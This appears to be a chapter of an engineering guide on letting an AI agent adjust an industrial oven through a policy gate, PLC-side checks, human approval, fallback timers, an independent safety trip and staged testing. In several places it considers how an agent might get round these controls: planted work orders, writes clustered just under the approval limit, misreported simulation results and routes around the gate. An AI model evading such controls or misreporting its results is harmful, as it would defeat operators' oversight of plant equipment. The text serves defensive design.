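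### How often people approve bad requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated reviewer, Auto Mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

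Anthropic sells this automated alternative, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But other studies had similar results. In Yan's simulated day, participants who reviewed every action approved about 40% of those that went beyond the task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80, users had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, often showing a command but not its effect.

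None of these studies involved plant operators, who are trained and know their equipment. Operators are also busy, and a shift with 58 approvals would exceed the 50 prompts at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

If operators approve 97% of the oven agent's requests, the rate at which Claude Code's users approve its prompts, the agent may be very good or the operators may have stopped reading the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. The plant shouldn't widen the agent's limits based on the approval rate alone. It can occasionally insert a bad test request that the gate will never write and see whether anyone catches it.

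### Dual approval

IEC 62443-3-3 requires control systems to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process, but only at the highest security level. Dual approval means that two people must agree before an action takes effect. The companion part on components, IEC 62443-4-2, limits dual approval to actions that need very high confidence, and gives a setpoint change in a critical process as an example.

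Moving the oven to 185.0 °C doesn't require two approvers, since a mistake would only produce some scrap. A change to a recipe that all twelve lines load might require them. So might a setpoint change in a chemical process where a wrong value could release something toxic, if the plant lets an agent request that at all. The agent never counts as one of the two approvers.

The benefit of requiring a second approver depends on the two people judging separately. If each misses 40% of bad requests independently, both miss 16%. If the second person trusts the first, both miss about 40%. The second approver shouldn't see the first one's answer before giving their own, and the system must reject a second approval from the same person.

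The component standard rules out dual approval when protecting health, safety or the environment requires an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown. If the oven passes 210 °C and keeps heating, the operator must be able to stop the burner with one button, and the independent trip at 220 °C acts without anyone's approval. The agent can raise an alarm, but shutting off the burner should not depend on someone approving the agent's request.

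### Whether approval is worth having

There are strong reasons not to rely on human approval. People miss most of the dangerous requests when prompts are frequent, and they get worse as the prompts continue. An approval can also shift the blame to an operator who had a minute to decide. Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions without human input, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another.

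Supporters reply that these results mostly concern frequent, poorly explained prompts. Anthropic found that the same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

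Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they don't make an operator expect trouble. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people using the best approval screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all the requests they saw were unsafe. An operator who sees one unsafe request a month would probably be less alert than they were.

The British safety regulator, HSE, is similarly cautious about relying on a person. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a plant to claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from a basic safety alarm that needs an operator's response. Approving an agent's request is a different task, but a plant would have little basis for claiming more for it.

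A plant should therefore send a request to a person only if it could tolerate that person approving it by mistake. At the oven, wrongly approving 185.0 °C may overbake half an hour's worth of parts, a loss the engineer has already accepted. The gate rejects 650.0 °C automatically, so a tired operator cannot approve it.

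## Checks in the controller and the safety system

Even when a write needs no approval, an operator can change the value at the panel after the policy check and before the write arrives. Suppose the oven's setpoint is 182.0 °C and the policy engine permits a write of 184.0 °C, but an operator sets it to 180.0 °C half a second before the write arrives. The PLC then stores 184.0 °C, a rise of 4 °C in one step, twice what the policy allows.

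The process can also change in that half second. If the belt jams, a hotter setpoint is wrong for parts that have stopped in the heat.

The rule itself may also be wrong. If an engineer updating the policy types 2850 instead of 1850, the gate's range check allows anything up to 285 °C. The recipe rule would still require approval for the higher temperatures, but an operator who approves a series of two-degree increases could raise the oven temperature a long way.

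The PLC can catch much of this because it can compare a request with its own current values just before using it.

### Request tags

To use this check, the plant stops the gate from writing the setpoint directly. The gate writes to request tags instead, and the PLC's program decides whether to copy the requested value into the setpoint. At the oven, the tags could look like this:

| Register | What it holds | Who writes it | Example |
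|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Requested value | Gate | 1840 |
| 201 | Expected old value | Gate | 1820 |
| 202 | Sequence number | Gate | 58 |
| 210 | Result | PLC | 1, accepted |
| 211 | Number of the request answered | PLC | 58 |

A request to go from 182.0 to 184.0 °C then works as follows:

1. The gate reads the setpoint, 1820, and the policy engine permits 1840.
2. The gate writes 1840 and 1820 to the first two registers. The PLC does nothing yet.
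3. The gate writes a new sequence number, 58, which tells the PLC that the request is complete.
4. On its next scan, the program sees the new number and checks the request.
5. If every check passes, the program copies 1840 into the setpoint.
6. The program writes the result, then the number 58. The gate reads both and tells the agent.

The expected old value must be the one the policy engine used. If the gate reread the setpoint just before writing and sent that newer value instead, the PLC would accept a change that the policy engine had evaluated against a different old value.

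```text
seq := req_seq          // copy the request, then use only the copies
new := req_new
old := req_old

if seq <> last_seq then
    last_seq := seq
    if mode <> AUTO or not belt_running or not sensor_ok then
        result := 2                     // not ready
    elsif old <> setpoint then
        result := 3                     // setpoint has changed
    elsif new < 1700 or new > 1900 then
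        result := 4                     // outside 170 to 190 °C
    else
        setpoint := new
        result := 1                     // accepted
    end_if
    ack_result := result
    ack_seq := seq
end_if
```

In the opening example, the PLC would find 1800 where the gate expected 1820 and return result 3, and the operator's 180.0 °C would stay. The check misses both changes if the operator sets 180.0 °C and a colleague then puts it back to 182.0 °C, because the old value matches again. A counter that goes up with every change would catch them.

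The PLC's limits are wider than the gate's 175 to 185 °C, so the PLC should rarely refuse a value that the gate permits. Even with the mistyped 2850 in the policy, the agent could not set a temperature above 190.0 °C. Someone other than the policy's author should set the PLC's limits, because an engineer who sets both could copy the same mistake into each.

After a restart, the PLC can carry out an old request again. Suppose the last request, number 58, was to go from 180.0 to 182.0 °C, and the PLC restarts at the recipe's 180.0 °C with `last_seq` back at zero. If the request tags kept their contents, the program treats number 58 as new, finds that the request's old value matches the current one, and raises the temperature without a new request. The program should therefore set `last_seq` to the number in the request tag before its first check.

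Request tags protect the oven only if the gate can't write to the setpoint any other way. The firewall should allow the gate to write to registers 200 to 202 but no longer to register 100, which holds the setpoint. The operator's screen keeps its access to register 100.

The main drawback is that the controller program has to be changed, with all the review that requires. Some machine builders lock their programs, and a plant that uses one of their machines may have to let the gate write the setpoint directly and accept the short gap.

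### Published practices for PLC programs

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 practices, recommends much the same arrangement for operator screens. It advises against letting a screen write directly to a timer or counter. The value should pass through validation logic in the PLC, which can check both the value and when it arrives. Limits on the screen aren't enough, because an attacker can send packets to the PLC without using the screen.

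If a value is out of range, the list allows the program either to substitute a harmless default or to keep the last correct value and log the event. In one example, the program sets an impossible valve pressure to zero. At the oven, a value of zero would let 20 m of parts go cold, so keeping the last correct value is better.

The list also recommends separate register blocks for reading, writing and validating, which simplifies firewall rules. The program should check that a block doesn't contain "part old, part new data" before using it. The oven's sequence number is there for this check.

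All these checks depend on the program staying as the engineers wrote it. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* therefore recommends an alarm when the program's checksum changes. On controllers that can't calculate a checksum, other software can compare the program with the original, perhaps once a day. A daily comparison could leave a removed check unnoticed for up to a day.

### NAMUR's Verification of Request

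NAMUR, an association for automation in the process industries, has a broader scheme for requests from outside the control system. Its recommendation NE 178, Verification of Request, has six steps. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) phrase most of them as questions in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*.

| Step | Question or action | At the oven |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorization | Who is asking, and what may they do? | Gate |
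| Request verification | Is the request complete and valid? | Gate |
| Mapping | Which values in the plant would change? | Gate |
| Propagation | Hold the request in a queue | Gate, while a person decides |
| Acceptance | Is the equipment ready? | PLC |
| Mapping verification | Are the new values plausible? | PLC, after the gate's own check |

The recommendation leaves the method to whoever builds the system. Zhao and colleagues put all six steps on one industrial PC beside the control system, with rules that engineers can edit. The PC collects plant values at set intervals, so its last two checks may use a reading up to one interval old. Request tags move those checks into the PLC.

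Zhao and colleagues tried eight cases on a laboratory plant. The system carried out the one valid request, which set a stirrer to 700 revolutions per minute. The other seven each tested a different check, and none changed the plant. In one, the system refused because a required person was absent. (One of the seven was only an empty queue, so the system refused six bad requests.)

One case per check shows that the checks can work, but not how often they would pass a bad request or block a good one. Operators triggered every request by hand, and no AI agent took part. The system compared values with fixed limits instead of simulating their effects.

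Several of the design choices would need changing for the oven's agent:

- **Relative changes.** A request can ask for a change of, say, 30%, which the system works out from the current value in the last step. If an operator changes that value while the request waits, the result changes too. The sample request has no field for an expected old value.
- **Saved requests.** The queue survives a power cut so that no request is lost. The oven's gate should instead discard its old requests after a restart.
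- **A trusted optimizer.** A program that runs on the same PC and proposes settings skips the first step, because only the system's manager can install it. An agent that reads work orders shouldn't get this exemption, however carefully someone installed it.

The system checks the equipment after a request leaves the queue, which helps because conditions can change while the request waits. For example, a maintenance permit can expire. Das likewise requires a fresh check of the operating mode and the interlocks at the last component that can refuse the write.

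NE 178 also returns the status of a request without revealing the plant's internal details, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*. The oven's PLC needs to return only its four result codes, and the gate can control how much explanation the agent receives.

### Sequences that stop halfway

Suppose the agent tries to speed up production by running the oven at 184.0 °C and the belt at 2.2 m/min. Under the gate's rules, this takes three writes, ten minutes apart. If the agent raises the temperature twice and then crashes, the belt stays at 2.0 m/min, and every part spends ten minutes at 184 °C instead of 9.1. Some parts may overbake before anyone notices.

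Changing the belt first avoids this. The process engineer's test parts cured well at 2.2 m/min with the oven at 180 °C, so a crash after the first write leaves the oven at a tested setting. A crash after the second write leaves it at 182 °C, between that setting and the agent's target. For the same reason, the temperature should change first when the settings are changed back.

The plant could also let the agent request both values under one sequence number. The PLC would check the pair together and accept both or refuse both. The gate would also need rules that cover the pair, since each request currently changes only one tag. The program could then change the belt and raise the temperature in steps, with no further requests from the agent. If the oven failed to warm within a set time, the program would return both settings to their recipe values.

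NE 178 has a similar rule, which Pakala and Diedrich (2024) explain in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*. If one request changes several values, the system must reject the whole request unless every change is possible. Their prototype shuts off the supply to a water tank. It first checks that the water level is above the midpoint between its lower and upper limits, then closes the inlet and outlet valves one after the other and reports success.

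The prototype assumes that both valves respond correctly. If the outlet stuck open, the tank would drain with no water coming in, and the requester would still get a success message. Checking a change in advance doesn't guarantee that it happens, so the controller also needs to check the valves' positions afterwards.

### When the agent falls silent

If the agent crashes after setting the oven to 184.0 °C, the oven stays at that temperature until somebody changes it. A timer in the PLC can limit how long this lasts. The program records when it last accepted a request from the agent, and if 60 minutes pass without another, it returns the oven to the recipe temperature and alerts the operator.

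The agent checks its results about every half hour, so the one-hour timer runs out after two missed checks. To keep the same setting, the agent can send a new request for the present value. At 2.0 m/min, 120 m of belt passes through the oven before the timer runs out, compared with 960 m in an eight-hour night without a timer. The timer works even if the gate has failed, because it runs in the PLC.

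A heartbeat, a signal that a program sends regularly to show it is running, is a weaker test than a new request. The agent's software might keep sending heartbeats while the model is stuck in a loop. A new request at least shows that the agent has produced another decision and that the gate has checked it.

The timer needs some care:

- It should undo only the agent's changes. If an operator has since set 188 °C for an unusual batch, the program should leave that setting alone.
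- Its length should be fixed in the program, where no outside write can change it. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* gives the example of an alarm timer that someone maliciously changes from 1.3 seconds to five minutes, so that the alarm may never sound.
- It should restore the temperature before the belt speed. If the agent left the oven at 176 °C and 1.8 m/min, speeding up the belt at once would send parts through a cool oven with less time to cure.

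NAMUR's recommendation NE 194 covers such checks for outside programs, such as optimizers, that supply setpoints to a control system. It includes a watchdog that monitors whether the program is available, limits on values and how quickly they change, fallback logic for switching the program off, and ways to handle partial operation. An agent that adjusts setpoints has much the same relationship to the controller, so a plant that already follows NE 194 may have some of the logic it needs.

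CISA and its partners recommend a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise setting thresholds for this switch, such as a minimum level of AI performance. The plant could return the oven to its recipe when scrap passes a set rate, even if the agent is still active.

The recipe value isn't always the best setting. If the agent had been compensating for a sensor that reads too high, returning to 180.0 °C would bring back the underbaked parts, so the operator needs both the alarm and the agent's last settings.

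### Reading back the value and the response

Result 1 shows only that the PLC copied the value, which a recipe may overwrite on the next scan. The gate should therefore read the setpoint again a few seconds later and then watch the measured temperature.

Suppose the engineer has timed several changes and found that the oven closes half of the remaining gap to a new setpoint every four minutes. After a change from 180.0 to 182.0 °C, the oven should be at about 181.0 °C after four minutes and 181.6 °C after ten. If the reading is still below 181.0 °C after ten minutes, the PLC can refuse further requests from the agent until an operator has looked at the oven.

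The measured temperature can also be wrong. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends comparing different measurements of the same process, and gives the example of a boiler, where the heat from the burner should match the rise in temperature. At the oven, higher gas use without a rise in the temperature reading suggests a faulty sensor or a loss of heat, such as through an open door. The comparison is less reliable for detecting slow sensor drift, because gas use also varies with the number and thickness of the parts.

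### Actions that can't be undone

Restoring a setpoint doesn't restore overbaked parts. Das puts the general problem briefly: "rollback is a process, not a protocol."

Some actions do all their harm at once. Suppose the same plant lets an agent add 5 kg of hardener to a tank of coating. The hardener goes in, but the reply gets lost. The PLC ignores a repeat with the same sequence number, but an agent that treats its request as failed may send a new request with a different number, and the tank then gets 10 kg. The coating sets in the tank, and no later command can remove the hardener.

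For an action that cannot be undone, the PLC should check the physical state as well as the request. It can weigh the tank before opening the valve and refuse a second dose for the same batch. If a reply is lost, the gate should report the result as unknown and leave the next step to a person. A fallback timer cannot help because there is no earlier state to return to.

### Simulating a write first

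A simulation can predict what a write will do before the PLC receives it. The gate's rules check the settings that would result from the write, but parts also pass through the oven while it is changing to those settings.

Suppose the plant later allows paired requests and larger steps. The oven is at 176 °C with the belt at 1.8 m/min, and the agent asks for 180 °C and 2.2 m/min. The test parts cured well at that final setting, so a rule that checks only the final setting permits the request. But the belt speeds up within seconds, while the oven takes four minutes to close half the remaining gap to its target temperature. In a simple simulation, the first parts to enter spend 9.1 minutes at an average of only about 178 °C. To prevent this, the engineer could have the PLC delay the speed increase until the oven has warmed up.

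The simulation has to run at the gate or somewhere else outside the agent's control, since an agent could misreport its own results. It also starts from the oven's sensor readings, so if the sensor reads 6 °C low, every predicted temperature is wrong by the same amount. The simulation would not catch a planted work order that asks for a normal temperature such as 184 °C.

Upkeep may be the larger problem. Zhao and colleagues describe work from 2020 that validated requests with a digital twin, a software model of the equipment, and object that this approach doesn't scale because each case needs its own model. A plant with twelve different ovens would need twelve models, and would have to update an oven's model whenever someone changed its burner or fan.

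The PLC's check is much cruder, but engineers can test it far more completely. The requested value is a 16-bit number, so they could send all 65,536 possible values and confirm that the program accepts only those from 1700 to 1900. The plant should keep this check even if it adds a simulation.

### The independent trip

The oven's safety system, which cuts the burner at 220 °C, needs its own temperature sensor, logic and gas shut-off valve. If it shared the PLC's sensor and that sensor stuck at 175 °C, the PLC would keep opening the burner valve to reach 180 °C, and the safety system would never cut the burner because its reading would stay below 220 °C.

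An interlock in the PLC's program can't replace a separate safety system, because a faulty program can disable the interlock and overheat an oven at the same time.

The safety system must also be independent of the agent and the gate:

- The gate, like the agent, should have no network route or password that would let it change the trip limit, reset a trip or switch the protection off.
- The trip must never wait for the gate's permission. Das keeps trip logic out of the system that authorizes commands, so a crashed gate can't delay a shutdown.

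The agent may still need to know that a trip has occurred. A wired contact can carry a trip signal from the safety system to the PLC, where the agent can read it. Where the safety system does share a network, *Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests making its registers read-only and having the firewall log every attempt to write to them. Any attempt from the gate's address should raise an alarm, since the gate has no reason to write to those registers. After a trip, the PLC should refuse the agent's requests until a person has found the cause and reset the equipment.

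Adding an agent can also invalidate assumptions behind the safety system. CISA and its partners say that AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and advise adding these to existing safety procedures. The oven's original safety assessment may have assumed that an operator changes the setpoint a few times a shift. If the gate's ten-minute wait were the only limit, an agent could change it 48 times a shift. The people responsible for safety should check whether the assessment still holds at that rate before the agent gets write access.

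None of this protects the parts. Das states that "most harmful writes never reach a trip setpoint". Das's draft includes no data for this, but it is plainly true of the oven. At 185 °C, the oven is 35 degrees below the trip but too hot for its recipe, and 960 m of belt would pass through it in a full night.

The plant's thinner coating, which cures at 165 °C, could be ruined much sooner. If someone loads parts with this coating while the oven is set to 185 °C, they bake 20 degrees too hot. The trip doesn't act, and the PLC allows the setting because its limits are 170 to 190 °C. The PLC's limits, like the gate's, should depend on the coating, and the operator should check the recipe before loading the belt.

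## Testing the gate and running it

The gate, the policy and the PLC's checks are all programs, and a mistake in any of them could let a bad write through. The plant should test them first where mistakes do no damage, before testing where they could ruin parts. CISA and its partners recommend the same general order, from simple test systems to real hardware and then production. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on AI that learns by trial and error, adds a step before live use. In this step, called shadow mode, the new software records what it would have done while the existing controller stays in charge.

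| Step | What is real | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | The policy | Every request on the test list gets the right answer |
| Tool server and gate with a mock device | The software and its messages as well | No refused request produces a write, and every fault produces a clear error |
| Real PLC with a simulated oven | The PLC and its program as well | The limits hold through crashes and restarts |
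| Live line, with writes recorded but not sent | Everything except the write | The process engineer finds no wrong permit in two weeks |
| A few low-risk tags | Everything, within narrow limits | Scrap is no higher than without the agent, and every setpoint change has a known source |

After fixing a fault, the plant should repeat the earlier steps, because a change that repairs one rule can break another.

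### The oven's test list

Each test should start from a request that the policy allows and change one thing. A request for 190 °C in manual mode would be a poor test of the range rule, because the mode rule would refuse it even if someone had deleted the range.

In these tests the recipe is 180 °C, and the belt runs at 2.0 m/min unless the request changes it.

| Limit or condition | Just inside | Just outside |
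|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature | 185.0 °C from 184.0 °C: ask | 185.1 °C from 184.0 °C: refuse |
| Lowest temperature | 175.0 °C from 176.0 °C: ask | 174.9 °C from 176.0 °C: refuse |
| Distance from the recipe | 184.0 °C from 183.0 °C: permit | 184.1 °C from 183.0 °C: ask |
| Step up | 182.0 °C from 180.0 °C: permit | 182.1 °C from 180.0 °C: refuse |
| Step down | 178.0 °C from 180.0 °C: permit | 177.9 °C from 180.0 °C: refuse |
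| Belt speed at 180.0 °C | 1.80 and 2.20 m/min: permit | 1.79 and 2.21 m/min: refuse |
| Belt speed at 177.9 °C | 2.10 m/min: permit | 2.11 m/min: refuse |
| Wait between writes | 10 minutes: permit | 9 minutes: refuse |
| Unit | 182.0 °C: permit | 356, meant as Fahrenheit, or a raw value of 180: refuse |
| Line mode | Automatic: permit | Manual or missing: refuse |
| Temperature sensor | Valid: permit | Faulty or missing: refuse |

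The wrong-unit requests break both the range and step rules. They show that the policy catches the error, but not that each rule works.

The list also needs requests that a correct tool server would never send:

- A burner start from the oven's own agent, and a setpoint change from an unknown agent.
- The word "never" in place of the minutes since the last write. The policy alone would accept it, so the gate has to reject it first.
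- Two requests a few milliseconds apart. If the gate checks both before it records the first write, both pass the ten-minute wait.
- The same refused request, hundreds of times. Tests of Industrial-AIOps found that 500 identical denied writes didn't trip a guard with a ceiling of 10. The tool server still denied the writes, but the guard had failed to stop the repeated attempts.

The plant should also test whether the agent can write without going through the gate. A tester can use the agent's computer and account to repeat the spare-tag test that was used to check the read server's access. The tester can also repeat it through SCADA, and then try to edit a test recipe. Every attempt should fail and leave a record.

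A refusal message doesn't prove that the gate blocked the write. *Device Context Protocol* (2026), which proposes a safer way for language models to control small devices, counts a call as rejected only if the software refuses it before any byte reaches the device. At the oven, a tester can capture the traffic between the gate and the PLC to check that a refused request produced no write.

The same work shows why testing only with a live model is not enough. On 675 calls captured from real models, its checks rejected only 11% of the out-of-range attempts and 6% of the unit mix-ups, because the models had already dealt with most of the errors themselves. An agent that usually converts units correctly will rarely trigger the rule that catches a wrong conversion, so someone has to write tests for that rule by hand.

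Finally, the engineer can delete the conditions one at a time from a copy of the policy, rerunning the list of tests after each deletion. If every test still passes, no test covers the deleted condition.

### What random testing can show

A program can also generate requests and compare the policy's results with those of a second checker, written from the plain-language rules by someone other than the policy's author. Suppose the plant tests 3,000 representative requests and finds no wrong permit.

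A gate that issues no wrong permits in 3,000 test requests could still have a true error rate above zero. If one request in 1,000 led to a wrong permit, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* clean tests is 3/*n*.

With twelve lines and 576 requests a shift, a rate of 0.1% would mean 0.58 wrong permits a shift, or roughly one every two shifts. The real rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. With three shifts a day, the plant would need about 1.9 million clean tests to lower the bound to one wrong permit a year, which would take about an hour at 2 ms per test.

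Representative test requests are harder to get than computer time. If the generator picks raw temperature values evenly from 0 to 65535, only about five in 3,000 fall between 175.0 and 185.0 °C, and the rest test little beyond the range rule. Requests based on the agent's real ones are better, but even those don't represent what it would ask for after reading a planted work order, so the bound is weak evidence of how the gate would perform in an attack.

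### Checking every combination

The oven's rules cover few enough cases to test every one. The temperature can take 201 values, from 170.0 to 190.0 °C in tenths of a degree, and the belt speed can take 61, from 1.70 to 2.30 m/min in hundredths, which gives 12,261 starting points. From each one, the agent could request any of the 201 temperatures or 61 speeds, for a total of about 3.2 million requests. At 2 ms each, testing them all takes less than two hours for one recipe.

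Testing every point on a grid of input values finds an error that affects only one of them, which random testing could easily miss. Formal checking proves a property for every possible input, including values outside the grid. It suits a plant with too many combinations of coatings and ovens to test each one.

Neither method can tell whether the limits are right for the parts, whether the sensor is accurate, or whether the agent has another route to the PLC. Some problems also lie in how the equipment responds:

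- A setpoint can be numerically valid but out of reach, as *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) explains with a cooling system already at full capacity. At the oven, a burner that is fully open under a heavy load can't reach 185 °C, whatever the policy permits.
- A series of safe commands can be pointless or harmful. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a gate for physics equipment that enforces limits such as maximum radio power. It doesn't judge whether an experiment makes sense.

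### The tool server and a mock device

In March 2026, Xavier and colleagues tested their IndustriConnect tool servers against mock devices (programs that answer like a controller) over Modbus, MQTT and OPC UA. They made 870 runs with 2,820 tool calls.

| Tests | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, including writes that the server should refuse | 480 | All succeeded |
| Faults, such as a wrong address or data type | 210 | A structured error every time |
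| Stress, such as simultaneous requests and restarts | 120 | One of the 12 tasks never succeeded |
| Recovery after a restart | 60 | All three protocols could reconnect |

In one fault test, the Modbus server had to reject 70000, which doesn't fit in a 16-bit register. An earlier version of the test also accepted a truncated number, so a server that silently changed the value could pass. Truncating 70000 to 16 bits would leave 4464, which is 446.4 °C at the oven.

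The task that never succeeded was an MQTT restart. The client waited at least a second before reconnecting, and the test allowed only one second. When the test allowed three seconds, the client recovered.

The other tests, like the normal runs, used fixed scripts without a live model or a plant, and the mock devices ran on the same computer as the servers. The servers had no per-user permissions or audit log, so the tests couldn't cover either.

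A mock can contain the same mistake as the server it is used to test. If a developer numbers registers from 1 in both, but the PLC numbers them from 0, every test passes and a write to the real PLC changes the neighbouring register. Industrial-AIOps therefore gives more weight to tests against an independent developer's server than to tests against one written by the same team, and the most weight to tests against a physical device.

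### A real PLC with a simulated oven

The next step uses a spare PLC of the same model, running the oven's program, while a computer supplies the sensor readings. Zhou and colleagues checked each of their PLC test set-ups before letting an agent use it. A similar procedure for the oven would be:

1. Send the PLC a known temperature and check that its output moves the simulated burner valve.
2. Run the oven for an hour without the agent. It should hold 180.0 °C.
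3. Bypass the gate and run a script that overbakes the simulated parts. The test equipment must detect it, or a broken measurement could make the gate look effective.
4. Restore the gate, then run the test list and the agent.

Before each run, Zhou and colleagues also restored the PLC's starting values, read them back and checked its operating mode. If a check failed, the run didn't start. Otherwise, a setpoint left over from one test could determine the result of the next.

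Crash tests also belong here. The tester can cut power to the gate halfway through a request, restart the PLC with an old request still in its tags, and stop the agent from sending requests for an hour to see whether the oven returns to its recipe. The simulated temperature matters as much as the stored value, because an accepted write may have no physical effect.

### Recording writes without sending them

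In shadow mode, the agent uses live readings and real work orders, and the gate logs each decision but sends no writes. The gate shouldn't have the PLC's write password yet, so that a wrong setting can't turn the trial into live control.

The recordings need careful reading because the agent's writes never reach the oven. Suppose the agent requests 182.0 °C and the gate records a permit, but the oven stays at 180.0 °C. Half an hour later, scrap hasn't improved and the agent requests 184.0 °C. On a live line this would be a 2 °C step, but here it is a 4 °C step, so the gate refuses it. The gate should at least tell the agent that it didn't write the first value.

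At 16 requests a shift and three shifts a day, two weeks produce 672 requests. If the process engineer finds no wrong permit among them, the upper bound on the wrong-permit rate is about 0.45%. This bound is weaker than the one from the random tests, but these requests come from the actual agent reading the plant's data.

### The first live writes

The plant could begin with one oven's temperature setpoint, limited to between 179.0 and 181.0 °C, on the day shift. If that goes well, it can add the belt, then the full limits, then the night shift.

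Shadow mode can't show whether the agent's changes reduce scrap, so the plant should now compare weeks with the agent to weeks without it. An agent can stay within every limit and still do worse than no agent. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) reports a set of tests in which an agent supervised ordinary feedback controllers on a simulated distillation column. The agent kept the column operable in all 50 cases but performed worse than the controllers alone under every type of disturbance.

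Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, took a similar approach on a real plant that dries air for a test chamber. Their agents first interpreted past plant data with read-only tools. In separate live runs, the agents changed setpoints through a single write path that checked the tag, range, step size, total change and waiting time. They brought the controlled value into its target band in 12 of 14 runs.

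The 14 runs are useful evidence from real equipment, but so few runs, all on the researchers' own plant, can't show how often such checks would permit a bad write. Their write path also checks for recent changes by a person, which would be worth adding at the oven so that an agent can't immediately undo an operator's correction.

### What each log entry holds

An engineer should be able to reconstruct a write from its log entry without asking the agent. For the move from 180.0 to 182.0 °C, the entry could hold:

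| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 01:40:12, request 57 |
| Who asked | oven-trimmer-1, its model and software versions, acting for process-engineer-07 |
| Request | Oven 1 temperature setpoint, 182.0 °C |
| State that the gate read | Setpoint 180.0 °C, measured 180.1 °C, automatic, 34 minutes since the last write |
| Decision | Permit, policy version 12 |
| Closest limit | Step size, with 0.0 °C to spare |
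| Approver | None needed |
| Sent to the PLC | 1820, expecting an old value of 1800 |
| Result | Accepted, and read back as 182.0 °C |
| Effect after ten minutes | Measured 181.6 °C |

The "closest limit" line adapts an idea from the distillation work, where every intervention by the gate should come with a named constraint and a margin. The gate should record the same details for refused requests as for permitted ones, and save the complete input it gave the policy engine so the plant can rerun the request under new rules.

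The log also needs testing. Industrial-AIOps once recorded failed calls as "ok" because its tools returned an error message in an otherwise normal reply. Plant staff should cause some failures on purpose and compare the log with the PLC's records.

Industrial-AIOps links its log entries with digests, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the digests, so the gate should send copies of the log to a computer that neither it nor the agent can alter.

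### Warning signs

| Sign | Possible causes | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise | A new coating, a unit error, planted instructions | The rule that refuses most often, and what the agent read beforehand |
| Writes cluster at a limit | A drifting sensor, an unsuitable recipe, an agent that avoids asking for approval | A second thermometer, then the scrap figures |
| A value changes with no logged request | An operator, a recipe load, a route around the gate | The panel and recipe records |
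| The setpoint changes but the temperature doesn't follow | A recipe that overwrites it, a burner at full output | The stored setpoint and the valve position |

A run of requests for exactly 184.0 °C deserves attention, even though the rules allow each one, because 184.0 °C is the highest value the agent can write without approval.

The third sign is the most serious if nobody can explain the change. Joo and Kim tested their agents on real incidents, including a series of setpoint changes that came from outside the agent's server. Their plant logs values about every 15 seconds, so a change that lasts a few milliseconds could fall between two readings. At the oven, a PLC counter that goes up with every setpoint change would reveal such a brief change.

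Automatic alerts can also overwhelm the people who receive them. CISA and its partners advise comparing how often false alarms and real problems occur. If an alert wrongly flags 1% of the 576 requests in a shift, it produces about six false alarms. With one bad request a month, staff would investigate about 500 false alarms for each real one. Alerting on the number of refusals in an hour would produce fewer false alarms than alerting on every unusual request.

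### When the process or the agent changes

Changes to the PLC program or tool server should trigger a review of the rules, as changes to recipes, sensors and tag scales do. The engineer who makes the change may not know that the policy depends on what they changed, so the maintenance form should include a question about the policy.

Industrial-AIOps can help find unreported changes. It compares an exported PLC program with an approved version and reports whether the files are identical, the logic has changed, or something has changed outside the parts it can analyse. The last result often means only a new comment, but an engineer still has to check.

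Before new rules go live, the plant should repeat the test list and run last month's logged requests through both the old and new rules. Every request that moves from "refuse" to "permit" needs an explanation. The Device Context Protocol project used this method after changing how its software describes parameters, running the same 295 calls through the new version. Old requests can't test a rule for a new coating, so that rule also needs new tests.

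Replacing the agent's AI model doesn't change the rules, but it can change what the agent requests. The earlier random tests and shadow recordings may no longer be representative of those requests, so the agent should go back to shadow mode for a while.

Lessons from incidents should also be given to the agent. In Joo and Kim's tests, agents used past lessons that were included in their prompt or the plant description they received, but seldom used lessons they had to search for in a journal. If a lesson concerns a dangerous write, the engineer should also put it in the policy.

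### Withdrawing the agent's access

An operator should be able to stop the agent's writes without stopping the oven:

1. The operator presses a button that tells the PLC to ignore the request tags. This works even if an intruder controls the gate.
2. The gate refuses new requests and cancels any that are waiting for approval.
3. An administrator revokes the agent's tokens and disables the gate's write account on the PLC.
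4. The operator either keeps the present setpoints or returns to the recipe.

Revoking only the login would be too slow, because a 15-minute token might keep working until it expires. The agent can keep read access during the investigation, unless an outsider may have taken over the agent.

CISA and its partners recommend that the plant's incident plans include ways to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should practise the bypass or replacement during production and time it. They should also know what else depends on the agent. For example, if the scrap report comes from the same software, switching it off would leave them without the figures they need.

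### Restoring known good values

Zhou and colleagues saved the evidence from each run before restoring anything, because recovery overwrites the values that show what happened. An operator at the oven shouldn't leave parts overbaking while someone copies files, so the gate can save the log and the current PLC values automatically when the operator presses the button.

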